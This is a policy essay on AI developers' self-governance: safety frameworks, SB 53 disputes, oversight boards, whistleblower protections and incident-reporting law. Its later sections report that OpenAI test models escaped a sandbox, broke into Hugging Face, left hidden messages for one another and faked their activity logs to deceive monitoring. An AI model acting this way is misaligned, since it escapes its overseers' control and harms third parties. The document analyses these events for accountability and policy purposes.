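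Safety frameworks are the most binding, at least on paper, because the developer states in advance how it will respond to particular test results. Five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### One framework, step by step

The two main disputes of 2026 over companies' safety promises depend on the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts test results by the same danger levels.

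OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track, and it has chosen three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Severe means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion doesn't qualify, so OpenAI deals with political manipulation through other rules.

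OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on each covered model before deployment, having decided beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached a danger level. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

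The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has reached a level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, for instance by human experts who try to misuse the model. The scores don't settle the matter, and OpenAI calls the decision a holistic judgement. For cybersecurity the levels are these (a zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about):

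| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets from a general goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard |

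If the model has reached a level, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They have to consider both a malicious user and a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation.

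OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this version clearly better than the previous one but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", since OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The complaint is fair, because a committee that wanted 99% confidence and one that accepted 80% could both find the risk "sufficiently" minimised.

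### What self-governance has going for it

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, can change their own rules overnight, and can intervene while a model is still in training, when few legal duties apply. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 illustrates these advantages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It was already pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for its latest models intended for deployment. The company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold and had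 expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A regulator could hardly have acted as fast and would have needed OpenAI's test results first.

However, some of this came only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools, which suggests that insiders can misjudge where the danger lies even if they know more than outsiders.

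A company will sometimes keep a rule that costs it money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Anthropic both set these limits and judged whether they had been violated. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked its chief executive about the model's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the model, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

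### Principles without enforcement

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gives the best-known argument against relying on company ethics in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had found them converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because the profession has supports that AI development lacked. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas an AI engineer works for an employer whose interests may conflict with those of the people affected. Medicine also has a long professional history from which doctors can learn what good conduct looks like, and tested ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor who betrays a patient can lose the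 licence to practise or end up in court, while the AI industry had no comparable penalties.

Safety frameworks address part of this problem. They give developers a method of turning a principle into practice, in which the developer sets a danger level and promises a response to it, but the method is new and poorly tested. The frameworks don't supply the missing penalties, and developers still have no duty of loyalty to the public.

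Critics also accuse companies of ethics washing, or publishing ethical commitments to look responsible and avoid legislation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where, by his account, industry representatives got the group to drop its "red lines". OpenAI's record can be cited both for and against the charge. The company has written that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments" and has asked for mandatory national rules. Yet it opposed SB 53, and the reviewers who graded companies for the AI Safety Index singled out its shifting positions on regulation.

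Companies' motives for adopting voluntary safety frameworks are hard to establish, but much of the objection to these frameworks holds regardless, because even a sincere one can persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. In California, however, voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation. Companies had already worked out what a framework should contain, and the legislature required large developers to have one and follow it.

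### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The developer sets its own danger levels and responses. It may also change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. California can therefore hold a developer to its current framework but does little to stop the developer from weakening it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

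This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is easier to prove that a precise one was broken. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under the Californian law. The document also serves as the public summary that the EU's code of practice requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework contains practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

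The new document repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word, under the name Tier 3, but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI commits only to withholding a model from deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. Its strictest promise now appears to lie outside the document that California makes binding, though a prosecutor might still act on it under the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies often separate their legal minimum from their ambitions, so the omission does not establish OpenAI's motives.

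### Did OpenAI follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company did so without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework requires at that level.

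*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that indirect tests had indicated, and its own experts had confirmed, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

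The words "in conjunction with" appear in the Preparedness Framework's column explaining the risk, not in the column listing the required safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI promises protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its developers' control. But the framework had already provided for this by allowing staff to argue that a misaligned model poses little danger because it can't act autonomously. On a plain reading, then, OpenAI could rely on the model's lack of autonomy as long as it made the case in a safeguards report, whereas on its own reading the duty never arose.

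The difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had assumed the worst when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but it avoided a duty by assuming the best when it was unsure about the model's autonomy.

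The critics' reading fits the text better, though a court might give weight to the rule's purpose. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so it decided what its own rule meant just when it needed the answer. Under a purely voluntary framework, that interpretation would have stood. SB 53 at least gives an outsider, California's attorney general, standing to dispute it if they choose. The attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

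### Did the models in the July breach reach the highest level?

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the same critics asked why the company had not declared them Critical and stopped. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Johnston thought a plain reading of the criteria led to the same conclusion, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits.

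Johnston also recognised that OpenAI might object that the flaws in this case were not severe enough, since the definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels". But a model also qualifies under OpenAI's definition if it devises and carries out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a hacking test, and they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in. The framework gives attacks that use new zero-day exploits as an example of novel operations. The fact that the models' safety filters were off does not help OpenAI's case, because its own method requires testers to use models that rarely refuse. It is still unclear whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target, and whether success against one company shows a general ability.

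OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On August 7 OpenAI stated that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had played no part in the breach. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical and, in *Path to Astra*, described it as the first model to receive that rating, so the company had not rated the research prototype from the July breach Critical. In its August statement, OpenAI did not explain how the definition applied to what the prototype had done.

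The critics also returned to the February dispute. Johnston argued that the July models clearly had long-range autonomy, whether or not GPT-5.3-Codex did, so they needed the safeguards against misalignment even on OpenAI's reading. The criticism has some force because OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring had not covered all runs with tools, although OpenAI could reply that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment.

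In practice, the promise to halt development meant that OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements while other training and evaluation continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. This may well be consistent with the promise, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified standards that would meet the Critical level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way on August 18.

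### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger they had defined in advance, according to the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded it. No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

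The grades should be treated with some caution. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised. Reviewers each chose how to weight the indicators, and nobody could verify what the companies said about themselves. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

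Anthropic's change drew the sharpest criticism. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. OpenAI similarly justifies the clause that lets it relax its safeguards by arguing that they can reduce the danger only so far once another developer has released a dangerous system without protection.

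The presence of careless rivals does not by itself make it pointless for one AI developer to stop. Suppose that five developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. If one of them stops, it falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. That reduction of about four percentage points is nearly as large as the 4.75 points it would be with only one competitor. Companies that call stopping pointless must also claim that it would make the other developers more dangerous, perhaps because the company that stopped would lose its influence over them or because its customers would move to someone less careful. That may be true, but it is hard to check, and a company that would lose a great deal of money by stopping has an obvious interest in believing it.

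Commercial pressure can keep a developer from stopping first even if it sincerely prefers that everyone stop. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. None specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

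## Boards, trusts and employees who report wrongdoing

To pause, a developer still needs someone inside the company to give the order, and its managers have the most to lose by giving it. Some companies have therefore given a formal role to people outside management, such as independent directors, trustees or advisers. Employees are another possible check, since they often learn of a problem before any director does and can report it. Managers can weaken both checks because they control most of the information directors receive and can fire employees.

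### Four bodies outside management

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post, including AI-generated content, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google set up its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 to advise it on AI ethics.

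| Body | Who appoints its members, and their financial ties | What it may see | What it can block or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | The foundation's board, from among its own directors; the foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | Management's briefings on safety tests for major releases, and reports on monitoring after release | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
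| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors; trustees hold no stake in Anthropic | Advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company | Elects directors, eventually a majority; cannot halt a release itself |
| Meta's board | Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other first members; Meta pays through a trust that it funded | Case files and Meta's answers to questions, some of which Meta has declined to answer | Can order Meta to restore or remove a post; can only recommend changes of policy |
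| Google's council | Google | Whatever Google chose to present | Nothing |

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over models, but it began with little independence. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI created it in May 2024, many of its members were already on the company's board. One member was the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* describes how former employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's 2025 plan to restructure its business. The two officials let a revised version go ahead that October on several conditions. The committee can now halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and its chair may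 not sit on the board of the business. At the time, most of the foundation's other directors sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business.

OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024 and would do the same for later models. Outsiders have little other evidence of the committee's work. If it privately demands a change and management makes it, the public sees only a release, just as it would if the committee approved everything. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about the committee and the Astra model, including why the company had deployed Astra although, by the company's own admission, it would be harder to monitor and more prone to evade monitoring.

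Anthropic's trust acts more slowly. The trustees hold a special class of shares that let them elect one director at first and eventually a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced the trust in 2023 but did not say how large the majority must be. The trust was in place when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, but nothing in the published description of the trust's powers would have let the trustees veto that change.

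Meta's board has the longest public record, though it concerns content and not how Meta builds its models. In February 2024 it ruled on an altered video of President Biden. Meta's rule covered only videos that AI had changed to make people appear to say things they hadn't said. The board agreed that the video could stay up but called the rule incoherent, and two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. This is the clearest case of one of the four bodies changing how a company handles generative AI, though the change was fairly easy for Meta to make. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

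Google announced its council, which had no power over the company, on March 26, 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met. Pressure from employees strongly influenced the council's fate. More than 2,000 of them had signed a petition against one of the eight members, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

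OpenAI's employees defeated a much stronger body. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business, chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could remove them. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman had his job back and three of the four directors had agreed to give up their seats. Fortune (2024) described those three as the board members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning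 AI that can do most of what people can.

Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later blamed the decision's reversal on money, arguing in *The Economist* that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The circumstances fit this explanation. Employees held rights to a share of future profits and expected to sell some of them soon, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to much of the technology, so it could credibly promise to continue the work without the nonprofit. The directors had legal control of the company, but it could have lost its main assets within a week.

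Others blame the directors. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their authority but had not warned the main interested parties, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. However, OpenAI did not publish the full review, and the board had reason to want the matter closed because it had just reinstated Altman.

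One can also read the reversal as an example of accountability. The old directors answered to nobody, and when they made a drastic decision and would not explain it, the people affected judged it and imposed a consequence. But the letter may not show what employees thought, because anyone who refused to sign had to keep working with colleagues who had signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, refused to sign and connects this with his dismissal. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's account.

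The main disagreement is over whether a better-prepared board would have won. It can't be settled from the events, because the directors never published their evidence. Their silence probably hurt them, since it gave employees nothing to weigh against their own interests. But even with a good explanation, the board would have had to persuade hundreds of people to risk a great deal of money, and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

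Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic step, and the consequences may deter a board that has the right to take it. Holding back one model is easier. Few employees would resign over a month's delay, so the power OpenAI's committee now has may be more usable than the old board's greater power. The directors elected by Anthropic's trustees have no such advantage. If they tried to remove Anthropic's chief executive against the wishes of the staff, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors did.

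### What an employee may report

OpenAI's staff prevailed in 2023 because almost all of them acted together, but an employee who reports a danger is usually alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

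SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts also covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A protected employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The protection applies even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

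Under California's AI law, an employee's report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a covered role who has authority to investigate. Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Luskin (2025) explains in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the company must update the employee every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. A court can quickly order a company to stop retaliating and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin objects that the statute does not specify back pay or damages, which whistleblower laws typically provide.

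Under SB 53, an employee in a qualifying job can report a danger or a violation before it has hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press seems to have misread the law when it reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, warnings about safety are protected only after someone has been hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents on the statute's list do involve actual harm, but that list determines which jobs qualify. Because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, employees in those jobs can report a failure to follow one as a violation. A safety researcher at OpenAI who agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex could have taken the matter to the attorney general.

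### Is California's protection too narrow?

The critics have a strong case even without that misreading. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which let any employee or contractor report any safety hazard. The expert panel that advised California's governor in June 2025 had recommended similarly broad coverage. Legislators narrowed the bill over a few days that September, after companies pressed for changes. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee now needs "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She overstates the burden of proof, since reasonable cause is enough. But an employee who foresees ten deaths can't rely on the provision about catastrophic risk.

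Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people were covered, more would use the protections unfairly, and companies could lose trade secrets or be drawn into public disputes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, stressed that it protects people who report unsafe practices that break no law. He called this a bold new step, but laws on aviation, cars and railways had introduced the same protection years earlier.

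SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company but not leaks to the press, so extending it to every employee would expose few trade secrets. This weakens Gandhi's argument. A better defence is that other Californian law covers part of the gap. The state's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who tells a superior or the government about a suspected violation of law, and Luskin notes that employees can also sue under the common law if a dismissal offends public policy. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of SB 53 therefore probably has some protection. The same engineer has much less when warning of a grave but lawful danger, the situation that worried the signatories of the 2024 letter. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, described the law as allowing engineers and other employees to raise safety concerns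 without risking their careers, which overstates the protection it gives most of them.

Who gets left out matters because people in different jobs notice different problems. A safety researcher is the person most likely to notice an alarming test result, but the engineer who runs the servers may be the first to notice that nobody is monitoring a test.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

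New York relies on its existing labour law to protect employees of companies under the RAISE Act who report wrongdoing. That law covers reports of what an employee reasonably believes is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It also protects former employees and individual contractors. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has used nearly the same words since 2025 and also covers reports of illegal conduct, so it protects employees who report a breach of SB 315's new duties. Both laws are broader than SB 53, but employment protections usually depend on where a person works. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so SB 53 probably applies to the largest number of relevant employees.

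In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and people who have left, and an employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive concerns breaches of EU law, so it too offers little to someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. An employee in California can use it, but a European rule probably could not save that person's job.

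No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who report wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed one in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of these proposals. It would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, and it would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal law has long used this standard for government employees, and courts have not taken it to require an imminent catastrophe.

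Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the July breach and told a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. Under SB 53, protection would depend partly on whether the breach threatened 50 lives or a billion dollars of property, and a break-in at a company that hosts AI models might not. The employee would be better protected if the company's poor monitoring also violated its published framework.

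### The dismissals of October 2026

News outlets reported in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the July breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which assessed models for OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes its public statement that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

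In a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, published on October 8, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press and denied any improper dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify limiting outside evaluators' access. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

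Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, METR's partner in that assessment. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with both concealing a leak and ordinary caution, and once they are gone neither side can use them to prove its account. An outsider can't tell from the public evidence who is right. The two accounts may even overlap, since OpenAI could regard how Korbak dealt with METR as a breach of its information rules while he regarded it as safety work.

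If the three worked in California, SB 53 is the first statute to consider. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that qualify, but it is less clear whether Wang did. Their concerns might qualify too, because OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in September, and weaker monitoring of such a model is arguably a catastrophic risk. The main obstacle is the law's list of recipients. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so SB 53 doesn't protect what an employee tells them, however serious it is. New York's law has the same gap, because it protects only reports to superiors and public bodies.

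The researchers would have a better claim if they had raised the same concerns with their superiors and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding test for a company that has explained its reasons only in general terms, although it could produce details in court that it has withheld from the press. Korbak's defence does not fit a whistleblower statute well. He says he was doing his job, and the law protects people who report on their employer, not those whom the employer assigned to speak to an outside evaluator.

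Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives took up the case on October 29. They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. Individual members of Congress cannot compel answers. The lawmakers also cited a report in *The New York Times* that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the July breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

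## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Incident-reporting laws require developers to notify an authority within a set time after certain kinds of events, whereas an employee who sees a danger can choose whether to tell an official. The transparency reports that accompany a release are public and describe tests the developer planned. Incident reports cover unplanned events, may describe flaws that others could exploit, and usually go to an authority in confidence. Arnold and Llerena give the main reason for making incident reports compulsory, which is that companies know much more than governments about what their models do and are reluctant to disclose the worst of it voluntarily.

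### What counts, and who must hear of it

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
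4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it passes the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars and the model contributes to it in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it may, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

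The AI Act uses a different concept, the serious incident. It defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in European Commission, 2025). The Commission's guidance concerns high-risk systems, whose providers report to market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the AI Office.

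The two approaches treat ordinary harm differently. If the pharmacy's AI assistant recommended a dose that killed a customer, the death could be a serious incident in the EU. It would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody stole the model's weights, the model did not escape control or deceive its developer, and only one person died.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, models with systemic risk |
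|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets days |
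| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate rule |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether internal use was involved | The same | The same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |

The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The other two deadlines are five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose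 AI models*.

A developer could satisfy the American state laws with a report containing only a date and a few sentences. If it later learns something worse, it "may" amend the report but does not have to. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large ones. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

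### The July breach and the four categories

Three of the four categories don't fit the breach of Hugging Face. The first requires an injury from interference with a frontier model's weights, and the third requires one from loss of control, but no one was hurt. The second comes closer. The models carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below a billion dollars.

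That leaves the fourth category, and every part of it has to be met.

The statute requires deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of solving the task. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, noted that Hugging Face had seen decoy activity, but those decoys would have misled Hugging Face rather than the developer. Better evidence came in August, when the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported METR's findings that the agents left secret messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Developers read such logs to learn what their models have done, so falsifying them is hard to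 describe as anything but deception.

The models subverted a control when they broke out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet. The logs are part of the monitoring.

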